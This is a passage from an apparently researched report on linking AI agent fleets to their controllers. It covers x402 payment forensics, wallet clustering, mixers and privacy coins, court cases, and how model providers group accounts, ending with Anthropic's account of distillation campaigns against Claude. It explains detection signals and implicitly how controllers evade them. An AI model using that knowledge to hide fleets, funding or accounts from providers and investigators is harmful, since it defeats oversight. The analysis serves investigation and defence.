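Other payments go into escrow, where a contract holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. On one such service, the Agent Commerce Protocol, every job uses the same contract, so the recipient of the x402 payment is the same for all agents, and the deposit carries no job number. The contract later pays the seller at an address recorded for the job, but none of these addresses matched a payout wallet that any agent had declared in the register. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited the one-time number of an x402 payment, 668 led to this contract. Xiong and colleagues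 count a link as clean only if the payment went directly to a wallet that exactly one agent had declared at the time.

These obstacles matter less to someone looking for a controller than to someone rating agents. If five agents share a payout wallet, nobody can tell which one earned a given dollar, but whoever holds the wallet's key can spend all the money in it. The register accepts a new payout wallet only with a signature from that wallet, so an agent's owner can't name a stranger's wallet without the stranger's cooperation. A shared payout wallet is therefore better evidence of a common controller than a shared first funder, although a platform that collects payments for its users would produce the same pattern. Escrow is a bigger obstacle for an investigator because it puts a contract that everybody uses between the buyer and the seller.

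### Who really pays through x402

Ling and colleagues tried to find out how many of the 136.7 million x402 payments on Base were between independent parties. They knew common funding alone would not answer this, because companies that hold wallets for their customers' agents often fund all those wallets from one treasury.

They therefore asked whether the money ever left the group. They looked at the addresses that received the most payments, which they call hubs, and traced the USDC that had funded each hub's payers. They grouped payers by funder only if the funder was "bespoke", meaning that nearly all its money went to one set of wallets and their hub. They also grouped batches of addresses that ended in the same unlikely string of characters. Sharing an exchange, a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) or a facilitator did not count as a link, because these services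 send money to people all over the network. For example, the rule did not merge three wallets first funded by the exchanges Binance and Gate with those exchanges' other customers.

The largest group centres on a hub that the payment company lnpay advertises as its own. A funder gave each of 337 wallets either 50 or 40 USDC, and the wallets then made 31.6 million payments to the hub. The hub received $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the funder. An ordinary seller has no reason to send its income to whoever funded its customers, so these return payments are much stronger evidence of common control than the initial funding.

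Across all of Base, 21.20% of payments were from a wallet to itself or within a linked group that sent no money outside. Three wallets that mostly paid themselves made nearly all the self-payments, and they stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 63.78% of payments stayed inside a linked group that also paid outsiders. The remaining 15.02% went to someone outside the payer's group. It takes the 112 busiest wallets to account for more than half of all payments, but only the three busiest groups.

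Some of the groups are linked only by shared funding, which is the weakest evidence. If the wallets in these groups all belonged to independent customers, the share of self-payments and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%. Neither figure gives the number of controllers. Ling and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that each group has a single controller, and they cite lnpay's own product page as an example of a company that funds customers' agents from a treasury. The returned money shows that the funder and the hub are closely connected, but not who instructed the 337 wallets' software.

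Making millions of payments to oneself can move a service up public rankings, which list services by number of payments. Facilitators cover the gas, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain forensics firm TRM Labs, covered more networks with simpler tests. It found 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.62 million. But the last test counts addresses, so a controller who paid one seller from ten wallets would pass it unless another test excluded those payments.

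Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in the ERC-8004 register or payments to more than one seller. The looser test gave an estimate of 7.5%, or about $1.9 million, and the stricter test gave 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge acknowledges that both tests assume an agent pays varying prices. They therefore miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly. Scripts also leave the same record as agents, so no test on the ledger can fully separate them.

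Hodge gives three reasons why it is hard to say who is responsible for an agent's payment. Owners can declare their agents in a public register, but most don't, and nobody verifies the declarations. No person approves the payment, so a company lacks the usual points at which to check or hold it. The payments are also tiny and very numerous, averaging about 26 cents in Hodge's data, so controls designed for human payments miss them. Only the missing declarations bear directly on finding a controller, while the other two reasons explain why companies may never start looking.

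Bitquery's total is far larger, $2.59 billion in August 2026 alone, because it counted every signed transfer on five networks, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. A single bridge contract accounts for 88% of that money. Two repeating patterns make up 83% of the payments that Bitquery classes as agents'. On Base, one wallet made 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days, about three every second. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses paid a few dozen others exactly one cent, 5.7 million times.

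Bitquery calls both patterns loops, but the evidence for common control is weaker for the two Base addresses than for lnpay's hub. The receiving address sent only six payments out in the whole period, so most of the money hadn't returned to the payer. The two addresses could have one owner, or they could be a very busy customer and its only supplier. To find out, an investigator would need to trace who funded the payer and wait to see where the recipient's money goes.

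### Linking wallets by how they behave

Investigators can use behaviour to check a link that funding suggests, or to find links between wallets that no funding connects. Two methods published in July 2026 each take one of these approaches.

Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and colleagues (2026), in *ZAPs*, group wallets with the same first funder into a family, then check whether the members behave alike. Most of them work for Zeru Finance, which sells wallet scoring, and they wanted to stop people from collecting rewards with many wallets. They compare features such as how often the wallets transact and how much they send. For each feature, they divide the standard deviation across the family by the mean, and then average the results. If four wallets make 9, 10, 10 and 11 transactions a day, the result for that feature is about 0.07. If they make 2, 5, 11 and 22, it is about 0.76. A low average suggests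 one controller, because independent people rarely behave so uniformly.

Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they remove exchanges and bridges before grouping wallets. They scanned 500 wallets, excluded 39 such funders, and found 32 families containing 97 wallets in total. More than half of the families were pairs, and the largest had eight members. Only nine families passed a further check on the funder. One pair had received and sent about $191 million, which looked more like exchange activity than reward farming, so the filter had evidently missed some infrastructure.

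The scan had no record of who owned the wallets, so it can't show how many families were correct. The paper's reported score of 0.923, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, is for a different part of the system, which judges wallets one at a time and was tested on wallets involved in hacks and phishing.

The exchange filter can also miss a common controller. The published procedure skips any funder with more than a set number of wallets, on the assumption that it must be an exchange or a bridge, so it would also skip a controller with a large enough fleet. It would miss a controller whose wallets each received their first money from an exchange too, because it discards that funder. Ling and colleagues' test handles large fleets better because it considers where the funder's money goes as well as how many wallets receive it. But their test needs the wallets to pay into a common hub, so it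 would miss thirty agents that buy from thirty different sellers.

Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, ignore funding altogether. They turn each wallet's history into a string of symbols that records the time since the last transaction, the structure of the computation it triggered, and the function it called. They then compress the strings with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Gzip saves space by replacing repeated passages, so two similar histories take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If C(x) is the compressed size of history x, and xy is the two histories joined end to end, the distance between them is:

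distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two histories compress separately to 1,000 and 1,100 bytes. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, the distance is 0.27, and the same script may well have produced both. If they take 2,000 bytes when compressed together, the distance is 0.91, and they have little in common.

The test used trading bots and wallets that had qualified for, or been excluded from, an airdrop by Hop Protocol, a bridge. Each sample contained 300 Sybil wallets, 300 ordinary users and 300 bots. On average, 75% of the ten wallets closest to a Sybil wallet were also Sybil wallets, compared with 33% by chance. Assigning each wallet to the class of its nearest neighbour gave the correct class about 70% of the time. A conventional model trained on labelled examples was correct about 80% of the time, but the compression method needs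 no training, which is useful when there are no labelled examples of a new kind of fleet.

Bartnicki and Chudziak also emphasise a recall of 92%, which they describe as the share of Sybil wallets with at least one other Sybil wallet among their ten nearest neighbours. If they calculated it that way, the figure is unimpressive, because a third of the sample is labelled Sybil and ten wallets picked at random would include at least one Sybil wallet about 98% of the time.

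A larger problem for finding a common controller is that the labels mark wallets as part of a Sybil operation without identifying which one. A match between two wallets with different operators therefore counted as a success, so the 75% doesn't measure how often similar wallets share a controller. Accuracy also fell from 69% to 62% when the method compared the later half of wallets' histories with the earlier half of others'.

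Both methods would probably produce more false matches among agents than among the wallets they were designed for. Many agents run the same open-source program on the same schedule, so wallets with unrelated owners can behave almost identically. The compression method would also have less data to compare. A wallet that pays only through x402 sends no transactions itself, and the computation its payments trigger is nearly the same every time, so the method would have to rely mainly on the timing, the amounts and the choice of sellers.

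## What mixers, chain swaps and privacy coins do to the trail

The first-funder rule works only when the ledger shows where an address got its money, and several widely used tools hide this. Most of them pool many users' money, so outsiders can see who deposited and who withdrew but can't match deposits to withdrawals. A user's anonymity set is the group of users they can't be told apart from.

Suppose a pool takes 1,000 deposits of one ether each, and somebody withdraws one ether to a new address. 600 of the deposits came after the withdrawal, so they can't have funded it. Another 350 came from addresses that also withdrew an ether, so their owners have probably taken their money back. That leaves an anonymity set of 50. A random guess at the depositor would now be right one time in 50 instead of one time in 1,000, and one more clue might be enough to identify them.

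Even 50 may be too high, because 50 is the number of deposits, not people, and a controller's own deposits don't help hide that controller. If 20 of the 50 deposits came from one controller's agents, at most 31 different people could have made the withdrawal. Without other evidence, there is a 40% chance that it was that controller.

### Mixing on Bitcoin

The oldest mixers, such as Bitcoin Fog, take custody of customers' coins and later pay each customer in different coins from the pool. The operator knows which deposit belongs to which withdrawal, so *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* (Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues, 2026) calls these services single points of trust. Police who obtain the operator's records may be able to undo the mixing completely. Outsiders can't easily measure the anonymity set, since it depends on how many customers the service had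 at the time.

CoinJoins, the joint transactions that break the common-input rule, don't need a custodian. A coordinator combines the participants' coins and new addresses into one transaction but never holds the coins, as MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *Evaluating usage of the Whirlpool Bitcoin privacy protocol* stresses. Each participant's wallet signs only if its owner gets the right amount back. In the basic Whirlpool transaction, which Samourai wallet users made, five participants each put in one coin and get back one of a standard size. There are 120 ways to match the five inputs to the five outputs, and the ledger doesn't show which is right.

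The equal outputs also make CoinJoins easy to spot. In *Adoption and Actual Privacy of Decentralized CoinJoin Implementations in Bitcoin* (2021), Stütz, Stockinger and colleagues detected 30,251 transactions from the Wasabi wallet and 223,597 from Samourai, with over 99% accuracy. An investigator can therefore usually tell that someone has mixed coins, and can leave these transactions out of the clustering.

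Users lose much of the protection by what they do after mixing. If someone spends two mixed coins in one ordinary payment, the common-input rule links them, and those coins no longer help to hide other users' coins. Stütz and colleagues found that in January 2021 Wasabi's anonymity set could ideally have been almost 75,000 addresses, but such clues reduced it to fewer than 25,000.

*Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values* (Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of loss up to April 2025 and found that it was smaller with newer software. Whirlpool users lost 30% to 50% of their anonymity sets, and users of the first version of Wasabi lost 25% to 40% for most of its life. Wasabi 2 users generally lost less than 20%. Most of the loss came within a day of mixing, and hardly any came after a year. These figures are probably too high,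 because the method assumes that an investigator can use every careless payment.

Gavenda and colleagues also tried to untangle the transactions directly by listing every way of dividing the inputs and outputs among users so that each user's amounts balance. In 220 small simulated transactions, the true division was always on the list. But the list grows exponentially with the number of coins, and nobody could compute it for a typical large Wasabi 2 transaction.

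Svenda and colleagues took part in about 600 of these transactions with their own wallets to find out how many people hide in each one. They measured how many coins one wallet usually contributes, and from that estimated that the average Wasabi 2 transaction now has more than 70 users. But they could still detect wallets that mix several times as much money as all the other participants combined, because the others mix too little to provide much cover.

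### Tornado Cash and its successors

Tornado Cash does the pooling with a smart contract, mainly on Ethereum. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe how it works:

1. The user's software generates a random secret. The user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, with a commitment, which is a number computed from the secret that doesn't reveal it.
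2. The contract adds the commitment to a list of all deposits of that size.
3. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list without showing which one.
4. The contract pays the sum to whatever address the user names. A third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal and pay the gas for a fee, so the new address doesn't need any ether beforehand.

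A one-time code derived from the secret prevents the user from withdrawing twice. The ledger still shows the depositing address, the receiving address, the pool, and the times of the deposit and withdrawal.

Every pool uses the same cryptography, but the anonymity sets differ in size. By August 2024, the 1-ether pool on Ethereum had received 60,877 deposits, while the 100,000-MATIC pool on Polygon, another network, had received 31.

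Béres and colleagues showed in 2021 that mixer users often reveal links between their deposits and withdrawals. According to Cristodaro and colleagues, Béres's team looked for users who withdrew to an address they had deposited from, sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses, or set the same unusual gas price for both transactions. *Tutela* applied similar rules to 97,300 deposits and found that 42,800, or 44%, were potentially compromised. Some deposits matched more than one rule.

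| Clue | Deposits it may expose |
|---|---|
| Other transactions link the deposit and withdrawal addresses | 18,900 |
| The same address deposited and withdrew | 18,600 |
| An address withdrew the same combination of sums that another had deposited | 16,200 |
| The user claimed a reward that depended on how long the deposit stayed in the pool | 358 |
| Both transactions had the same unusual gas price | 102 |

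Excluding these deposits reduced the anonymity sets by 37% on average. The links are possible but unconfirmed, because nobody has a list of who made each withdrawal.

Cristodaro and colleagues extended this to three networks. Address reuse and direct transfers linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals, depending on the network. Adding a timing rule raised the totals to 34.7% on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain. These higher figures deserve much less trust, because the rule pairs each deposit with the next withdrawal, and a busy pool always has one, even if the two are unrelated. According to the abstract, statistical tests support these pairs, but the test described in the paper covers direct transfers between addresses.

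People with more to hide make fewer of the mistakes that link deposits to withdrawals. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 thefts in which the thieves laundered about $1.1 billion through Tornado Cash or a newer system, Railgun. Only 1.48% of the thieves' addresses both deposited and withdrew funds, and only 1.27% showed a direct transfer between a depositing and a withdrawing address. No rule that relies on such mistakes worked in more than four of the 27 cases.

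Fu and colleagues therefore stopped trying to match deposits with withdrawals and asked which transactions belonged to the same theft, which is closer to the question of a common controller. On average, 90.1% of the deposit addresses in a theft case shared a funder with another deposit address, and a third of the case's deposits fell within its busiest hour. A program called MixGuard learned such patterns from some of the thefts and was then tested on others. In a typical group it produced, about 98% of the transactions came from the same theft. In one case it grouped together 228 withdrawals that 19 addresses had made over almost four days.

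That result is impressive, but it probably overstates how well the program would work on an unknown fleet. The labels came from public investigations, and investigators who can't see through a mixer rely partly on timing and shared counterparties to decide which withdrawals belong to a theft. MixGuard uses the same signs, so its score may partly measure how well it agrees with earlier investigators. It also did worse outside the test. Of 80 transactions it flagged in data from January 2026, 55 belonged to four known thefts, and a manual check of the other 25 found no clear sign of laundering. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) is more cautious and treats the withdrawals it picks out only as leads.

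Much of the demand for privacy on Ethereum has since moved to Railgun. *The Anonymity Gap* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cambridge analysis in which Railgun's share of transactions among Ethereum's major privacy protocols rose from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Railgun accepts any amount of many different tokens, and users can pay each other inside the pool without revealing the sender, recipient or amount. These private payments make tracing harder because the money withdrawn may have changed hands several times. But the variety of tokens can help tracing, because a rare token that someone withdraws can only have come from earlier deposits that could have supplied it.

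Guo and colleagues applied only such logical constraints, with no assumptions about how people behave, to 186,356 withdrawals from Railgun and a similar system, Hinkal. This reduced the anonymity sets by 40% to 59% on average. A single address remained for 1,228 withdrawals (0.7%), and more than ten remained for about 98%.

Investigators can link more withdrawals to deposits if they make assumptions about how users behave, but those links are less certain. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026) linked 17.65% of Railgun's ether withdrawals on Ethereum to a deposit. For 8.98% of withdrawals, the link was a direct transfer between the deposit and withdrawal addresses. Huseynov and colleagues think many of these transfers happen because users believe an address funded from the pool is clean, then top it up from one of their old accounts when it runs low.

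Another 6.10% went to an address that had made a deposit earlier. Huseynov and colleagues say this rule can't produce false links. That seems too strong, because users can withdraw to any address, so the withdrawal could be a payment from somebody else. Some of these users also had no choice, because Railgun checks deposits against a blocklist and lets flagged money return only to the address it came from.

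### Monero and Zcash

Privacy coins hide payment details by design. Each Monero payment names a ring of coins, made up of the coin being spent and decoys taken from the ledger. The payer's signature proves that they own one of these coins without revealing which. *ART* (2025) explains that one-time addresses hide the recipient and a further technique hides the amount. Outsiders can still see when a transaction happened and which coins are in the ring. The standard ring has had 16 coins since 2022, so a single payment has few possible sources, but the number grows as an investigator tries to follow the money through further payments.

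The main way to attack a ring is elimination. Every spent coin produces a unique code that stops its owner from spending it again, so each coin can be the real one in only one ring. If an investigator learns that a coin was spent in one payment, it must be a decoy in every other ring that includes it. Early versions of Monero allowed payments with no decoys, which exposed many coins and made chains of these deductions possible. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) and another paper from that year found ways to trace a majority of transactions.

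Those results are now out of date. In *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018) tested the old rules after Monero had changed its protocol. The Monero ledger had split into rival currencies more than once, which let owners spend the same coin on both sides of a split. When the two rings for one coin had only one member in common, that member had to be the real coin. Hinteregger and Haslhofer could identify only a small number of coins this way, but when they checked the old rules against them, the rules did not do significantly better than random guessing.

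More recent work, such as *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024), looks for clues in wallet software bugs. Monero's developers plan to abolish rings with an upgrade called FCMP++, which would let a payer prove that they own some coin on the entire ledger without naming any decoys. *From Transactions to Records* (2026) still describes the upgrade as planned. If it works as intended, investigators will no longer be able to rule out decoys in a ring to find the coin that was spent.

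Unlike Monero, Zcash makes privacy optional. Ordinary Zcash payments are as public as Bitcoin's, but users can move coins into a shielded pool, where zero-knowledge proofs hide the sender, recipient and amount. Payments into and out of the pool remain visible. The anonymity set in principle includes everyone with coins in the pool, which makes it far larger than a Monero ring. But low use of the pool has left its users with little anonymity, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of mixing methods, whereas every routine Monero payment adds possible decoys for others.

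Early users of Zcash's shielded pool often moved coins in and soon took them out. Quesnelle (2017), in *On the linkability of Zcash transactions*, matched these round trips and linked 31.5% of all coins sent to shielded addresses. *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018) also found that only a small percentage of transactions stayed inside the pool. Its general rule linked another 3.5% of the value after more specific rules had been applied. At the time, a desktop computer took 30 to 60 seconds to create a shielded payment, which probably put many people off, so neither percentage is much of a guide to Zcash today.

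In June 2026, developers repaired an error in the part of the pool called Orchard that might have let someone create counterfeit coins. They thought it unlikely that anyone had, but they couldn't rule it out because the pool's records are hidden. *Pricing the Unprovable* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest net outflow from the shielded pools coincided with this admission. Such departures also matter for tracing, since the users who stay have fewer others to hide among.

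### Swaps between chains

A swap turns one currency into another, for example ether into Zcash, usually through a service that takes a payment on one ledger and makes one on the other. Neither ledger records the other payment, so a search of only one ledger ends at the service. But both payments are usually public. If $1,000 of ether reaches the service at noon and $995 of Zcash leaves it four minutes later, the two payments are probably part of the same swap, unless the service handled several similar swaps in those minutes. The anonymity set is the customers who swapped about the same value at about the same time, and it can easily be a single person. The service's own records may also link the payments directly.

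*Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018), a study of the swap service ShapeShift, found that 4.3% of the Zcash that people received through swaps went directly into the privacy coin's shielded pool, and another 8.2% went there after a stop at a public address. Few users did this, but the sums were worth over $10 million at the time. An investigator who matches the two halves of such a swap can trace these coins only as far as the pool.

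Investigators who work on one network often face this limit. Fu and colleagues saw stolen funds enter bridges on Ethereum but did not follow them to other chains.

### What changes with a fleet of agents

None of these studies looked at AI agents, so their results apply to fleets only by inference.

A mixer hides who pays for a fleet of agents better than it hides the links between their wallets. Suppose a controller withdraws ether from Tornado Cash to a new address and funds thirty agents' wallets from there. An investigator can't easily trace the money back past the pool, but the first-funder rule still links the thirty wallets to each other. The rule fails if each wallet's first money comes straight from the pool, for the same reason it fails with exchanges. The investigator then has to rely on timing, amounts and the wallets' later activity.

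Agents that buy things continuously need a steady supply of money, so regular top-ups might stand out. Thirty withdrawals every Monday morning, for example, would be conspicuous in a quiet pool. This is conjecture, because the closest measurements are of bursts of activity among thieves and top-ups by Railgun users, and neither involved small payments on a schedule. Fleets also may not need frequent withdrawals, since x402 payments are typically so small that even one 0.1 ether withdrawal from Tornado Cash's smallest ether pool would cover hundreds of payments.

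The idea that automation makes it easy to keep wallets apart is also conjecture. It is plausible because most of the links that researchers recovered came from carelessness, and a program doesn't reuse an old address through inattention. The thieves showed that careful separation defeats the simple rules, although nobody knows how much of their work was automated. But a program with a bug will repeat the same mistake in every wallet it manages, which could expose all of them, whereas one human slip would expose a single wallet.

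Privacy coins hide agents less completely than they hide people, at least for now. An agent must swap Monero for a stablecoin before it can spend the money through x402, and from then on its payments are visible again.

### The legal position in the United States

In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash's contract addresses on its sanctions list, which effectively barred Americans from using them. The Treasury argued that criminals, including North Korean state hackers, were laundering stolen money through the service and that it had failed to stop them. Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They said they wanted privacy for lawful reasons, and that the law allows the government to block property, not software that nobody owns.

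A federal appeals court agreed with them in November 2024. It held that contracts which nobody can change, or stop others from using, are not property under the sanctions law, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, as Huseynov and colleagues note. The decision concerned only one sanctions law and didn't protect the people behind mixers from criminal charges.

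Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, went on trial in New York in 2025. Prosecutors argued that he had run a business for profit and kept it going when he knew criminals were using it. His lawyers replied that he had written software and never controlled anyone's money. That August, the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

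The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy charge that year. Prosecutors said the two had knowingly moved criminal proceeds and encouraged criminals to use the service. *you fixed your receiving privacy*, a blog post by davidebtc186, reports that Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four, and that Rodriguez warned the same reasoning could one day apply to Bitcoin miners.

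Privacy advocates object mainly to treating these developers as money transmitters. They say the term should cover only companies that hold customers' money, which neither Tornado Cash's developers nor a CoinJoin coordinator does. They also argue that publishing code is speech, and that people have ordinary reasons not to show their whole financial history to everyone they pay. Prosecutors answer that a service can move money without holding it, and that their cases concern what the defendants knew and did, not the code alone. Prosecutors have won convictions with this view, but the custody question also affects most newer mixers, which are built so that nobody holds the users' coins.

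These actions also changed how well each tool hides its users. Daily transactions on the main version of Tornado Cash fell by 97% after the sanctions, according to an analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, so investigators had far fewer recent deposits to match each new withdrawal against. On Bitcoin, the FBI shut down Samourai's coordinator in April 2024 and Wasabi's main coordinator closed voluntarily that June, but Svenda and colleagues found that Wasabi 2 mixing has since risen above its earlier level under a new coordinator.

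## How model providers link accounts to one customer

A mixer can hide the source of an agent's money, but not the requests the agent sends to its language model. Unless the controller runs the model on their own hardware, a company receives each request and charges an account for it. A controller may spread a fleet of agents over hundreds of accounts, for example to get around usage limits or keep operating after a ban, so providers try to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

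They have more to go on than an investigator with a public ledger, but strangers can share every kind of record they use.

| Record | What suggests one customer | Why strangers may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Several accounts charge the same card | An employer or reseller pays for many people |
| API key | Many machines use one key | A company gives its staff one key, or a thief has copied it |
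| IP address | Accounts connect from the same address | Offices and mobile networks put many users behind one address |
| Sign-up details | Email addresses or company names follow a pattern | Colleagues use the same email domain |
| Timing | Accounts start and stop together | Popular software wakes agents on the same schedule |
| Prompt structure | Accounts send the same long instructions with small changes | Users copy a published template |

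An API key belongs to one account, so it links the machines and agents that use that account but doesn't link the account to others. The provider also may not have some records, because customers can buy access to many models through a large cloud company, which bills them and holds their card details.

An account may seem ordinary until it is compared with others. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes that a fake account can have a real-sounding name and a believable profile, so its method evaluates a whole cluster of accounts at once.

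### From shared records to groups

A provider can combine these records in a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Some of the points are accounts and the others are identifiers, such as a card or an IP address. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Draw a line from each account to every identifier it has used.
2. Give each identifier a weight, with rare identifiers weighing more than common ones.
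3. For each pair of accounts, add up the weights of the identifiers they share.
4. Keep the pairs whose total reaches a threshold, and discard the rest.
5. Treat accounts that the remaining links connect as one group.

A provider can use a simple formula, log(N/n), to weight an identifier, where N is the total number of accounts and n is the number that use the identifier. Search engines use the same formula to give rare words more weight than common ones.

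Suppose a provider has a million accounts. A payment card used by 10 of them has a weight of log₁₀(1,000,000/10) = 5. An office network with 2,000 accounts has a weight of about 2.7, and a browser version with 250,000 accounts has a weight of 0.6. With a threshold of 4, the card alone links two accounts, but two colleagues who share only the network and the browser version score 3.3 and are not linked. If the provider counted the network as a full link, it would link about two million pairs of accounts merely because their users work in the same building.

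Adding the weights makes sense only if the identifiers are independent. If the company installs an unusual browser on every office computer, and 5,000 accounts use this browser in total, its weight is 2.3. Any two colleagues then score 5, and the whole office becomes one group. But once the provider knows that two people share an office, their shared browser adds almost no information.

Rarity is also an imperfect measure of how strongly a shared identifier indicates common control. Four relatives with separate accounts on one home connection share an identifier with a weight of 5.4, more than the card's. The formula also gives a card less weight the more accounts a controller puts on it. At 5,000 accounts the card's weight falls to 2.3, below the office network's, although one person's card on 5,000 accounts should worry a provider far more than the same card on ten. Providers therefore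 need different weights for cards, addresses and browsers, preferably learned from accounts whose owners they know. The probability that two accounts share a controller also depends on how common such fleets are, so even a well-made score does not give that probability by itself.

As in Bitcoin clustering, one wrong link in step 5 can merge two large groups of accounts. Some systems reduce this risk by requiring the accounts in a group to have many links to one another.

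### Accounts that act in step

The best public evidence on how well account grouping works comes from social networks and webmail. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram to look for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time.

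SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either something the attacker has a limited supply of, such as an IP address, or something the attacker wants to promote, such as a page. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The system then compares two accounts over a period such as a week:

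similarity = matched actions ÷ (actions of both accounts − matched actions)

If two accounts each upload ten photos and eight of the uploads match, the similarity is 8 ÷ (20 − 8), or about 0.67. If only two match, it is about 0.11. SynchroTrap keeps pairs whose similarity is above a threshold and groups the accounts they connect. It compares only accounts that share an object, because comparing every pair of Facebook's 600 million daily users would take too long.

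In August 2013, the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five activities the system monitored. Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts in each activity.

The inspectors checked whether accounts were malicious, but not whether one attacker controlled every account in a group. Many of the accounts belonged to other people. Among those that promoted rogue apps, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners, while 29% were fakes. The staff also discarded small groups because they found the results reliable only for groups of more than about 200 accounts, which is far larger than a fleet of thirty agents.

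Cao and colleagues also report that a few IP addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users on one day, so a shared address can be weak evidence of a link between accounts. On a service with 600 million users, such an address would still have a weight of 3.8 under the simple formula, so a very large service would need a higher threshold than the 4 in the example above. SynchroTrap, which doesn't weight addresses by rarity, avoids most of the problem by requiring accounts to match repeatedly in time as well as address.

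An attacker can respond by spreading the actions out. Cao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of accounts that could use one address or target undetected, but the limit has 50 digits with their example settings of one-hour windows over a week. Their economic argument is more convincing. Spreading the same actions over more days or addresses costs the attacker more, and customers who pay for fake followers usually set a deadline.

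Timing would probably be a less reliable sign of common control among AI agents, as it is among their wallets, because unrelated agents often run the same program on the same schedule. If they also connect through the same cloud company's address, they could match in both timing and address week after week.

### Accounts that use the same machines

*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) analyzes only which IP addresses each account uses, not timing. It targets botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. A criminal has a limited number of infected computers and accounts, so the same computers tend to log in to the same accounts.

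EvilCohort matches accounts to the IP addresses they used during one day. It drops accounts with few addresses, then links each remaining pair with a strength equal to the number of addresses they share. Every shared address counts equally, no matter how many other people use it.

A standard method called Louvain then finds the groups. Each account starts in its own group. The method moves an account into a neighbour's group if this makes the links inside groups stronger than chance would predict. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

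Stringhini and colleagues tested different cut-offs on a day's data from a large webmail service, which included 170,427 accounts already known to send spam.

| An account must use more than | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts among them | Flagged accounts judged innocent | Groups judged innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 addresses | 135,602 | 94,874 | 9.1% | 1,327 of 3,133 |
| 5 addresses | 77,910 | 51,868 | 3% | 580 of 1,291 |
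| 10 addresses | 25,490 | 16,626 | 1.7% | 48 of 116 |
| 65 addresses | 1,331 | 1,247 | 0% | 0 of 6 |

With a cut-off of ten, the system flagged 1,217,830 accounts in 17,803 groups over five months, and an estimated 1.9% of those accounts were flagged wrongly. If the provider had instead judged accounts one at a time, flagging every account with ten or more addresses, 32% of the flagged accounts would have been innocent.

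The standard for a correct group was lenient, though. A group counted as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers, so any innocent accounts in it did not count as errors. The last column of the table is also less reassuring than the one before it, because about 40% of the groups were wrong at the chosen cut-off. Those groups averaged only nine accounts, however, while the malicious groups averaged 370 or more. Stringhini and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong groups were ordinary people on one local network whose internet provider kept changing the network's address. People who use Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, could also look like a group because they all appear to connect from the same set of machines.

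Small groups were therefore a problem for both systems, and a fleet of agents may well be small. EvilCohort would also ignore an agent running on a single rented server, because the agent would have only one address. That address is still useful if thirty accounts connect from it, but the provider has only one shared identifier to rely on.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of a model provider tracing accounts to their controllers. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's language model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the companies were distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Developers commonly distill their own models to make smaller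 versions, but Anthropic objects that these customers broke its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

Much of the evidence that the accounts belonged together came from the prompts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Plenty of ordinary customers might ask for that, but variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic says it traced the activity to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata (information sent along with a prompt), signs in the infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. The evidence it describes differs by company.

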